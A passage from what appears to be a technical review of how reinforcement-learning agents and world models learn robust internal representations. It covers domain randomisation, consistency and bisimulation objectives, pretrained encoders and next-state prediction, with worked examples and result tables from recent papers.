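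When several errors interact, the method divides responsibility among them using Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting each error over all possible orders of correction. Suppose a run scored 15 instead of 21. Correcting error A alone raises the score to 18, correcting B alone raises it to 17, and correcting both restores 21. Correcting A therefore adds 3 points if done first and 4 if done second, so its share is the average, 3.5. Correcting B adds 2 points if done first and 3 if done second, so its share is 2.5, and the two shares add up to the six points lost.

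Testing every combination of steps would take far too long, so Li and colleagues divide the run into blocks, discard those with no effect and subdivide the rest. In the Atari game Pong, they blacked out the agent's screen at scattered moments, and its score fell from 21 to 15. Only two of the blackouts mattered, at steps 536 and 1,311. The first made the agent lose a point, but not until about step 600, so anyone who examined the moment of the loss would have missed the cause.

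In Pong runs of 1,000 steps, the method found the harmful blackouts using 148 replays. A version without the subdivision failed with 5,000 replays. In a much simpler grid world, the method found all the planted errors in a run of a million steps. The method relies on harmful errors being few and not cancelling one another out.

In all of these experiments, an altered simulator stood in for the real world and an unaltered one for the learned model. The researchers could therefore return to any moment and try again. An engineer can't do that with a real car at a junction, and would first need a simulation faithful enough to reproduce the failed drive.

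The method identifies the step at which an error affected the outcome, but not which part of the agent failed. To find that part, one could use the kind of causal intervention described earlier to replace the agent's internal state at that step with the state it forms from an undamaged image. If the agent then acts correctly, the damaged state caused the wrong action. If it still makes the same mistake, the fault is more likely to be in the planner or the model's predictions.

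## Training with varied data and invariance objectives

Engineers can also train a policy for invariance, so that its representation stays the same when irrelevant features change. But too much invariance stops the representation from changing when relevant features do.

Suppose the camera above a robot arm is slightly loose, so an engineer trains the encoder to give the same vector whenever the picture shifts by the equivalent of 2 cm on the table. On a plain table, a shifted picture of a cup at 30 cm looks just like an unshifted picture of a cup at 32 cm, so the two positions must share a vector. The same applies to 32 cm and 34 cm, 34 cm and 36 cm, and so on across the table. The encoder then no longer represents the cup's position, and the arm can do no better than reach for the average position. If the positions have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the arm typically misses by about 10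 cm. In practice, training also rewards success at the task, so the encoder is more likely to lose some precision than all of it.

### Varying the simulator

In domain randomisation, an engineer trains the policy in a simulator whose settings ξ, such as lamps, textures, camera position and friction, change at random. Training minimises the average error over the settings,

E over ξ of E over o given ξ of ℓ(π(o), a),

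where o is an observation generated with settings ξ, a is the correct action and ℓ measures the error. (Adversarial training instead searches for the most damaging change.)

Simulated training scenes should vary so widely that the real world falls within their range. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) adds that giving policies trained this way a memory helps them adapt. For example, a car with a memory could judge the road's grip when it first brakes, instead of using one compromise for all roads.

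Visual variety in training can greatly improve a policy's success rate in unfamiliar scenes. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) tested a humanoid robot's policy in scenes with an unfamiliar appearance. With no visual variety in training, the policy succeeded in 5% to 20% of attempts, depending on the part of the task. Training with random plain colours and lighting raised this to 66% to 70%, and training with a full range of realistic materials raised it to 81% to 86%.

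Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the variations one by one in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, a study with more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation, and changed the variety of the demonstrations but kept their number at 100 per task. The next table shows success rates averaged over five tasks, such as stacking bowls.

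| What varied in training | Unfamiliar simulated conditions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Extra objects on the table | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 46.2% | 34.2% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Varying the background trains the policy to make the same movement in different-looking scenes, because the background doesn't affect which movement is correct. A higher table, however, requires a different movement. The most useful single variation was therefore one that changed the correct movement, which probably forced the policy to locate the object instead of repeating a memorised path.

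Jin and colleagues also changed some settings at every frame instead of once per episode. This raised average success on the real robot by about 6 points each for camera position and background, but by less than 1 point for lighting. They did not change the table height during an episode because that would have altered the task mid-movement.

Reinforcement learning in a simulator without variation raised average real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding variation raised it to 42.8%. A policy that learns from its own attempts encounters situations that clean demonstrations leave out. This may help for the same reason that the taxi model learned a better map from random walks than from shortest paths, though the extra training may also explain some of the gain.

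The ranking of the variations doesn't hold for every robot. *VLK* (2026) tested a walking humanoid in simulation while varying both the lighting and the camera. The success rate was 41% with no variation in training, 48% with varied cameras, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both. Lighting had been one of the less useful variations for Jin and colleagues' robot arms.

More variety also stops helping at some point. In *AffordSim* (2026), a real robot arm had to pick up a banana placed within a 10 cm window and put it on a plate. π0.5 succeeded in 10% of trials after training with a fixed banana position and in 30% after training with a matching 10 cm window. Training with wider windows of 15, 20 and 30 cm gave 40%, 50% and 40%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the final drop is a difference of one trial. The wider windows also came with more demonstrations, up to 2,700 instead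 of 300, so the gains beyond 10 cm may come from the amount of data rather than the wider placement.

### Comparing altered copies of an image

Domain randomisation corrects the policy's actions and affects the representation only indirectly. A consistency loss acts on the representation itself. The engineer makes an altered copy τ(o) of a training image, for example by changing its colours or blending in another picture (a technique known as data augmentation), and adds to the training loss

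‖φ(τ(o)) − φ(o)‖².

If the car's reading for a red light is 1 in the original image and 0.5 in a darkened copy, the pair adds 0.25.

An encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a consistency loss of zero, so training must also keep different situations apart. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, do this with a second term. If f₁ and f₂ are the vectors for two images of different states, the pair adds

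max(0, 0.5 − ‖f₁ − f₂‖²).

The term is zero once the squared distance reaches 0.5, but an encoder that gave every image the same vector would incur a penalty of 0.5 for each pair.

Much of the training data consists of static scenes seen from several cameras or under different lighting, which are easy to collect because they need no robot movements. Tests on two real robots included putting a pen in a cup and opening a tap. Average success under new camera angles, lighting and clutter was about 40% higher than with plain imitation, and more than 18% higher than with variations made by image generators. Each method had 20 real-world trials.

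The rule for choosing "different states" crudely treats any two images from different demonstrations as different, even if the cup and the arm are in the same places. The second term then pushes the images' vectors apart, which could train the encoder to preserve an irrelevant difference.

The method also allows the encoder's output to depend on the camera. A small extra network on top of the encoder produces the vectors f, and another loss trains the encoder to retain how the camera moved between two views. This may be an advantage, because converting a position in the image into an arm movement requires the camera's angle.

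Agents that plan with a world model have an additional problem, because an error in the first internal state can grow as they predict further ahead. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, therefore apply consistency to the predictions too. If D predicts the next internal state after action a, and o′ is the next image, the loss for one step is

‖D(φ(τ(o)), a) − φ(o′)‖².

In each training batch, all starting images receive a small random shift, and half are also blended with an unrelated picture. The next image o′ receives only a small shift, so the blended images have to lead to the same predictions as ordinary ones. A separate loss compares the encoder's outputs for lightly and heavily altered copies of the same frame.

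The researchers trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of visual change. The tests covered six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies balance and move, and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. The researchers added their method to two agents, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. The table gives average returns over ten training runs and includes SRM, the strongest competing method, which uses augmentation but no world model.

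| Agent | DeepMind Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |

On Robosuite, TD-MPC2 with VIGOR beat SRM by 44% on average, but by 16% when Park and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the scores. Much of the advantage therefore comes from a minority of runs with high returns.

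The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them in turn on two tasks from each benchmark. Without consistency in the predictions, the agent kept 89% of its score on the Control Suite tasks but only 46% on Robosuite. Without the separate encoder loss, it kept 93% on the Control Suite tasks and 88% on Robosuite. More augmentation was not always better, since using only heavy alterations, on every starting image, cut the score to 48% on the Control Suite tasks and 62% on Robosuite.

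### Distances based on rewards

With augmentation, the designer decides which changes are irrelevant, whereas a bisimulation objective derives this from the task. Two states should be close together in the representation if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar futures, however different the states look.

*Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the exact distance as

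d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [(1 − c) · |r(s₁, a) − r(s₂, a)| + c · W(P(·|s₁, a), P(·|s₂, a))],

where r is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one set of next states into the other. It measures that distance with d itself, so the definition is recursive. If each action leads to a single next state, W is simply d between the two next states.

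Suppose the car is waiting at a light, with c = 0.5. Driving on earns −1 at red and +1 at green, and either way takes the car to the same road beyond the junction. Braking earns 0 and leaves the car and the light unchanged. For driving on, the bracket is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. For braking, it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × d, where d is the distance between red and green. This distance is the larger of 1 and d/2, so d = 1. For two red lights in front of different buildings, the rewards and futures are the same, so d = 0. An encoder trained to match these distances would separate red from green and discard information about the buildings.

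The distance shrinks when rewards come late. One step before the junction, no reward depends on the light, so the distance between a red and a green light ahead is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Ten steps before, it is about 0.001. A larger c slows this decline but doesn't help if every recorded reward is 0. Every distance can then be 0, and the objective pushes the representations of red and green lights together. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, propose adding intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself, and limiting the size of the representation.

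Computing the exact distance is impractical with camera images, so *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trains an encoder to make the distance between two internal states approximate it. This method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), and many of its successors compare only what happens under the current policy. But if the car happens to brake more often in front of blue buildings, two otherwise identical red lights can have different expected rewards. The distance between them is then no longer 0, and the encoder learns to keep the colour of the building.

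*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of this type on simulated bodies, across 370 combinations of task and distraction. It compared them with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which also trains the encoder to predict rewards and the next encoded state. RAP, one of the five, did best on most tasks with images, but SAC and DeepMDP were competitive. DBC, another of the five, was consistently the worst. The grey video backgrounds common in earlier studies were hardly more difficult than plain ones for SAC and DeepMDP, so success on them is weak evidence of robustness.

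They also measured how well the encoder ignored distractions. Let P be the average distance between representations of the same state with different distractions, and N the average distance between randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P).

If P is 0.2 and N is 0.8, the factor is 0.6. The factor is 1 if distractions have no effect on the representation, and 0 if they move it as far as a random change of scene does.

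Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the distance objective to isolate its effect, while a SAC agent gathered the data. This encoder filtered out some distractions, but less well than one trained only to predict its next internal state. Combining the two objectives was generally no better than prediction alone. Normalising the encoder's output often helped more. On a task in which a robot finger turns an object, normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000.

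The factor can miss a serious fault. Most random pairs differ in something obvious, such as the car's position, so an encoder could score close to 1 while giving red and green lights the same vector. Detecting this fault would require pairs that differ only in the light's colour.

More recent papers disagree about how to repair the bisimulation distance. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual definition of the reward difference is imprecise, and that the relative weight of differences in reward and in future states should adapt during training. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) objects that the approximate distances are not guaranteed to converge to a true bisimulation. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a bisimulation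 objective on a vision-language-action model.

### Starting from a pretrained visual model

An encoder may also gain its invariance before it learns the task, by training on a large and varied collection of images. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing DreamerV3's visual encoder, which normally learns from scratch, with DINOv2 or with CLIP, another widely used vision network. They tried freezing the new encoder, fine-tuning its last quarter and fine-tuning all of it.

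Schneider and colleagues had found that pretrained encoders made such agents generalise worse. Jones and colleagues point out that the shifts in that study were mild and of a kind the agents had already encountered in training, so they added changes in features that had stayed constant during training.

In the first environment, a simulated arm picks up household objects. The easy shift introduces new objects in new positions, and the hard shift also replaces the light wooden table with a darker one. In the second environment, a car drives along a motorway in CARLA. The policy is trained in clear, bright weather, then tested in fog and rain, and finally in fog or storms in the dark.

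The easy shift lowered returns by only 4.7% on average, and the standard encoder did better than the pretrained ones. Under the other shifts, the pretrained encoders did better. The table shows how much of its return in familiar conditions each agent lost.

| Shift | Standard encoder | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Darker table | 106% | 28% (last quarter fine-tuned) |
| Fog and rain | 79% | 6% (frozen) |
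| Fog or storms in the dark | 87% | 33% (frozen) |

A loss above 100% means the agent did worse than one acting at random. On the darker table, both the arm with the standard encoder and the arms with fully fine-tuned pretrained encoders tended to turn their cameras away.

Jones and colleagues then plotted DreamerV3's internal states in two dimensions. States from the familiar and the darker table formed separate clusters with the standard encoder. They largely overlapped with frozen encoders, and the overlap shrank as fine-tuning increased. Agents whose states overlapped more also generalised better.

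The researchers measured forgetting by testing how well each encoder's features could still classify ordinary photographs. Accuracy on this test correlated with returns on the darker table (0.86) and in the worst weather (0.92), but each correlation compares at most seven kinds of agent, with three training runs each. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in three of four comparisons, fine-tuning the last quarter of the encoder gave better results under the hardest shift than freezing the encoder, even though fine-tuning caused more forgetting.

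Pretraining did not make the agents learn faster. As with OpenVLA, freezing the encoder could also hurt performance, and CLIP did poorly when frozen in the driving task.

### Gains outside the varied conditions

Training on one kind of change may help only with that kind. *PerturBot* (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 with three kinds of perturbation and tracked three "grounding" scores. Each kind alone raised one score by 0.23 to 0.25 and the other two by at most 0.03. Success rose from 42% to between 52% and 56%, but each figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so these gains could be due to chance. Combining two kinds raised success to between 64% and 68%. The extra LIBERO-Plus demonstrations also helped far more with moved cameras than with new starting poses.

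*RobustVLA* (2025) found more transfer between types of disturbance. It trained π0 to withstand disturbances to both its inputs and its actions, which raised average success by 14.0% over 17 perturbations and barely changed success in normal conditions (95.5%, compared with 96.0%). A version trained without input disturbances still handled dead pixels better, and one trained without action disturbances still handled biased motor commands better. A policy that can recover from a bad movement, whatever caused it, is less vulnerable to a bad image.

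The results on real robots are harder to interpret. Training with varied table heights and camera positions helped most, even though Jin and colleagues did not deliberately vary either in their real-world tests, where they changed the background, lighting, objects and positions. This looks like transfer to other kinds of change, but the real tests probably contained small shifts in table height and camera position, because a real setup never matches the simulated one exactly.

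Park and colleagues obtained good results in *VIGOR* with three different image alterations and conclude that consistency matters more than the choice of alteration. But all three change an image's appearance and not its geometry, and the method still had difficulty when the camera rotated.

### Higher scores without a steadier representation

A policy can become more robust even if its representation stays unstable. Suppose a robot trains under warm and cold kitchen lamps. Its network might represent a full cup with one pattern under warm light and another under cold light, and learn to hold the cup upright in response to either. The robot would succeed more often under both lamps, but a green lamp might produce neither pattern, and the robot would tip the cup. Domain randomisation does not prevent the network from learning separate patterns, because its objective depends only on the actions.

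The success rates from Jin and colleagues, *VLK*, *AffordSim* and the humanoid study with varied materials are therefore evidence of better behaviour but not of steadier representations. The same is true of the gains Yang and colleagues report on real robots.

Luo and colleagues measured the representation most directly, with the denoising factor. Jones and colleagues plotted internal states, as did Park and colleagues. In both studies, the internal states of agents that coped better overlapped more between familiar and changed conditions. Like the earlier plots of OpenVLA's activations, these plots can suggest a difference but don't measure its size. None of these measurements involved editing the representation to check that its stability caused the better scores.

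A more precise test would be easy to run in the simulators used for domain randomisation. They can render the same scene under two different lamps in turn, then again with the cup moved. Comparing the encoder's outputs for these images, before and after training, would show whether the representation had become less sensitive to the lamp without becoming less sensitive to the cup's position.

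## Training a model to predict its next internal state

Varied training and invariance objectives require an engineer to choose what to vary or ignore. Another approach trains the policy to predict what follows each action, using what actually happens as the training signal. To make these predictions, the policy must keep track of facts that don't affect its next action.

Suppose a taxi can only turn north at two intersections, A and B, like those in the distinction test. After that turn, a taxi from A can only go east, and one from B can only go west. A network that learns to choose the next turn can give A and B the same internal state, because "north" is right at both. A transformer can later recompute the taxi's position from the whole list of turns, so next-token training does not directly require it to carry the position forward.

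Maximising reward leaves a similar gap. If a car's driving policy is rewarded only for today's drive, the reward does not train it to represent brake wear that will matter next month.

A more demanding goal is for h to be a belief state, a summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does:

P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | hₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ),

where xₜ is the t-th token and T is the length of the sequence. This is the property of sufficiency, extended from the next action to the whole future.

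### The loss and the danger of collapse

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer together with a small second network, the predictor. The predictor receives the transformer's final-layer activations hₜ and the next token, and guesses the activations that will follow:

ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

Training minimises the average of

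−log p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + λ₁ · S(ĥₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · KL(p(· | hₜ₊₁) ‖ p(· | ĥₜ₊₁)).

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. S measures the distance between the predicted and actual next states, growing with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The last term compares the token probabilities that the output layer computes from the actual state with those it computes from the predicted state. The predictor can also run on its own predictions for several steps, with a loss at each step. After training, the transformer can work without the predictor.

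Suppose the states after the turn north are +1 for a taxi from A and −1 for a taxi from B. If A and B share a state, the predictor gets the same input for both, so its best prediction is 0, which is off by 1 each time. Training can remove this error by giving A and B different states, but it could also do so by making the two later states the same. At the extreme, the model could give every history the same vector, as can also happen with a consistency loss.

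The next-token loss prevents this complete collapse, because the later states must differ for the network to predict "east" in one case and "west" in the other. Teoh and colleagues also use a stop-gradient, which treats hₜ₊₁ as a fixed target at each update, so the distance term moves only the guess. When they removed the stop-gradient from the distance term in a test on short stories, prediction error fell slightly, but the states became less informative about later words.

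If the next-token and next-state predictions are both exact, hₜ is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. The last state before the end predicts the final token. If hₜ₊₁ is enough to predict every token after it, so is hₜ, because hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token and, together with that token, gives hₜ₊₁.

The theorem rules out merging two situations with different futures, but it allows the network to split one situation into several. For example, a state that recorded every past turn would also be a belief state, yet it could differ between two routes to the same intersection. The theorem therefore guarantees sufficiency but not stability. Any pressure to merge the routes must come from something else, such as the predictor's small size.

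### Taxi rides, sums and stories

Teoh and colleagues trained networks with 88 million parameters on the Manhattan random walks. They compared their method with next-token training, multi-token prediction and joint multi-token prediction. In the detour test, random legal turns replaced 75% of the network's choices.

| Training objective | Valid rides | Valid rides with detours | Compression score | Effective rank |
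|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 87.0% | 0.32 | 215.8 |
| Next state | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

Multi-token prediction did just as well on detours, so the ten-point gain does not depend on predicting internal states. The gain may also be limited to random detours, since it was only one point on adversarial detours in the later reanalysis of the taxi networks.

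Teoh and colleagues interpret the low effective rank as a sign of a compact map, whereas in PPO a low rank accompanied collapse. The good detour results support their interpretation, though researchers measured rank at a different point in each network.

The next task, Countdown, requires the network to combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can turn 90, 8, 20 and 50 into 24 by computing 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. This takes planning, because the first step makes sense only in view of the last. Next-token training solved 33.1% of problems. Predicting one extra step ahead raised this to 39.2% with multi-token prediction and 54.8% with next-state prediction. With eight extra steps, the scores were 57.3% and 58.7%, so predicting states helped most when the network predicted only a short way ahead. Most of next-state prediction's one-step gain came from the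 distance term, which reached 50.7% without the KL term.

In the Path-Star task, several arms lead out from a central node, and the network must list the path to a given end node. Only the first step requires a choice, because each later node follows from the list of connections. A network can therefore get most of the path right in training without learning to choose the correct arm. Next-state prediction solved nearly 100% of problems on all three graph sizes, and none of the other methods did.

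The benefits were much smaller for a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Its average score on multiple-choice tests was 58.8% with either next-token training or one-step state prediction, and 59.2% with two-step prediction. State prediction also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 10.8 to 10.9 instead of 10.5.

The predictor worked well on language. Although it was trained to predict only two steps ahead, it could draft several tokens of Wikipedia-style text in a row, and the main model accepted an average of 4.6 per draft. The transitions it had learned evidently held beyond two steps, even though the model's test scores barely changed.

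### Multi-token prediction and illegal shortcuts

Multi-token prediction adds output heads for tokens further ahead. In the notation of *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), the k-th extra head contributes the loss

−Σ log p⁽ᵏ⁾(xₜ₊ₖ₊₁), summed over t.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to predict several tokens ahead makes its internal states more similar for histories that lead to the same future. This can help a network recognise that two routes have reached the same place, but it can also create false connections.

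The problem appeared in a small linear model whose training data contained only two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. Learning to predict E two steps after A also strengthened the connection from A to D, which neither route contains. This happened because D also leads to E, so moving the prediction from A towards D makes E more likely. The training signal rewards reaching the right destination even if the intermediate step is invalid.

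Their remedy adds two terms to the loss. Let ĥₙ,ₖ be the internal state from which the network predicts the token k steps after position n. The added terms are

0.1 · Σ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − hₙ₊ₖ₋₁‖² + 0.1 · Σ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − e(xₙ₊ₖ)‖², summed over k from 2 upwards and averaged over n.

The first term pulls the prediction towards the state that the network reaches after processing the real intermediate tokens. The second, "semantic" term pulls it towards e(xₙ₊ₖ), the network's learned vector for the target token.

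Unlike the predictor of Teoh and colleagues, this one does not receive the intermediate tokens. If the taxi might go east or west, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the two resulting states, which may not correspond to any real place. This should matter less for shortest routes to a known destination, because the taxi usually has little choice of direction.

On an artificial street network of 100 nodes, the average probability of an illegal shortcut was 2.2 in 100,000 with next-token training and 13.3 in 100,000 with four-token prediction. The added terms lowered the probability for four-token prediction to 8.2 in 100,000, still almost four times that for next-token training.

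Zhong and colleagues then trained networks on the shortest-path version of the Manhattan data. Their detour test replaced only 1% of the network's choices with legal turns.

| Training objective | Accuracy of position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.926 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
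| Four tokens | 0.964 | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 70.8% |
| Four tokens with added terms | 0.943 | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 72.7% |
| Eight tokens | 0.964 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens with added terms | 0.967 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

Distinction precision was highest with next-token training and lowest with the full eight-token method. With the added terms, it rose from 0.298 to 0.327 for four-token prediction and fell by less than the sampling error for eight-token prediction. Zhong and colleagues say that their method preserves or even raises this score, but that is true only compared with plain multi-token prediction.

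The full eight-token method had lower distinction precision than next-token training (0.285 versus 0.357), and this is the best-established difference between the two among the four map and detour measures. The drop is about 3.5 times its standard error, if the uncertainties printed with the results reflect sampling over the 1,000 trials. The method's gains over next-token training in compression and detours are each about twice their standard errors. The added terms improved eight-token prediction by 1.7 points on detours, which is within sampling error.

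Training routes seem to matter more than the choice between the two objectives. The next-token network that Teoh and colleagues trained on random walks completed 85% of rides with 75% of turns forced, while the best of these shortest-path networks completed 73% with 1% forced. The two results come from different networks and test rides, but the gap between them is far larger than any difference within the table.

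### A jet engine with known wear and fouling

A policy can also learn about different parts of the world from reward than from prediction. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) compares the two on TurboSens, a simulated turbofan (the type of jet engine used on most airliners). The agent sees only noisy sensor readings, not the engine's two hidden conditions, wear and fouling. Wear builds up slowly. Fouling is a layer of dust and deposits that hides the wear until the agent's maintenance removes the deposits.

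Suppose each unit of wear or fouling raises an engine's temperature reading by one degree. A reading 10 degrees above normal could come from an engine with 2 units of wear and 8 of fouling, or from one with 8 of wear and 2 of fouling. Removing all the fouling would leave the first engine's reading 2 degrees above normal and the second's 8. An encoder can distinguish the two conditions only by combining readings over time.

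The true amounts would be hard to measure in a real running engine, but the simulator provides them, so the researchers could check the encoder's representation directly against the state it should have recovered.

An encoder trained with PPO tracked the fouling, which the policy had to react to, and discarded the wear. The other encoder used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting representations of observations instead of the raw observations. It recovered the wear better but ignored the fouling, so neither training signal alone produced a complete internal state.

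The best way to combine JEPA and PPO was to train the encoder with JEPA, freeze it and then train a policy on top with PPO. This matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and recovered the wear better. The same encoder could also serve policies for other tasks.

The equal reward is puzzling, because the policy needed to react to fouling and the frozen encoder was meant to filter it out. Perhaps the encoder retained enough fouling information for control, or the default reward could be earned in another way. Tracking wear more accurately did not increase the reward. It might under a reward that penalised running a worn engine, but that reward would also encourage ordinary PPO to track wear.

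The clean separation of wear from fouling may also be partly due to the simulator's design. The simulated engines in *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026) have ten health indicators that decline at different rates, and maintenance partly restores the engine's health instead of just clearing a layer that hides it. An encoder might not divide those indicators as cleanly between the two training signals.

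Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2026), in *Deep SPI*, train on reward and prediction together instead. They warn against simply adding prediction losses to PPO, because an update to the encoder also changes the policy and can push it beyond the limit that clipping is meant to enforce. They therefore subtract the prediction errors from the advantage, inside the clipped objective:

U = A − α₁ · (reward error) − α₂ · (next-state error).

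An action now counts as less advantageous if the model predicts its consequences badly, and clipping limits changes to both the encoder and the policy. If prediction errors are small enough, states that are close together in the representation are also likely to have similar expected returns. They can still differ in ways that don't affect reward, such as the wear in the turbofan example.

### Whether better prediction improves action

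Training an encoder to predict observations favours whatever accounts for most of the change in them. Suppose the encoder can keep only one number about a street, either the brightness of a flashing shop sign, which has a variance of 9, or the brightness of a traffic light, which has a variance of 1. If both are equally predictable, tracking the sign removes nine times as much squared error, though only the light matters for driving the car. Predicting internal states instead of pixels can avoid this problem by leaving out the sign, but it can also leave out useful information, as JEPA did with the fouling.

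Nor does the observation stream necessarily reveal what matters to the reward. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) proposes measuring this as

‖P r‖² / ‖r‖²,

where r is the direction in the internal state to which the predicted reward is most sensitive, and P keeps only the part that would affect upcoming observations. If r has a component of 3 along a direction that observations reveal and 4 along one they don't, the score is 9/25, or 36%. The other 64% could be wrong without causing any error in those observations. The measure is imperfect, because rescaling one coordinate can change it without altering what the model computes.

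A more accurate world model may not change what an agent does. *Learning from World Feedback* compared four designs whose average squared prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two, and found their planning performance statistically equivalent. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) calls this objective mismatch. Good predictions of reward and value can also conceal errors that matter for planning, as Vakalis (2026) points out in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*.

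*Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) argues for the more direct test of checking how a model's prediction responds to a known change in the control input. If pressing the brake harder shortens a car's stopping distance by 3 metres but the model predicts a reduction of only half a metre, the model is a poor guide to braking, even if it predicts ordinary drives well.

The part of the model that learns to predict may also differ from the part that acts. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track the result of up to 12 successive shuffles of five objects. The predictor, running on its own predictions, was still more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 shuffles. The transformer trained with it, which normally produces the output, could not generalise beyond 12. Teoh and colleagues did not study how their method changes the structure of the representations.

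Most of these experiments took place in simulated or artificial worlds, where the training data can cover most situations. In a larger world, the average loss can be low even when the model makes large errors in places the policy seldom visits. If a car takes a certain side road on 0.1% of its drives, an error of 20 there adds only 0.02 to the average loss per drive, but a planner that chooses that road faces the full error. Delgrange and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting short runs from 128 simulated environments in parallel instead of longer runs from 8, which covers more states with the same amount of data.
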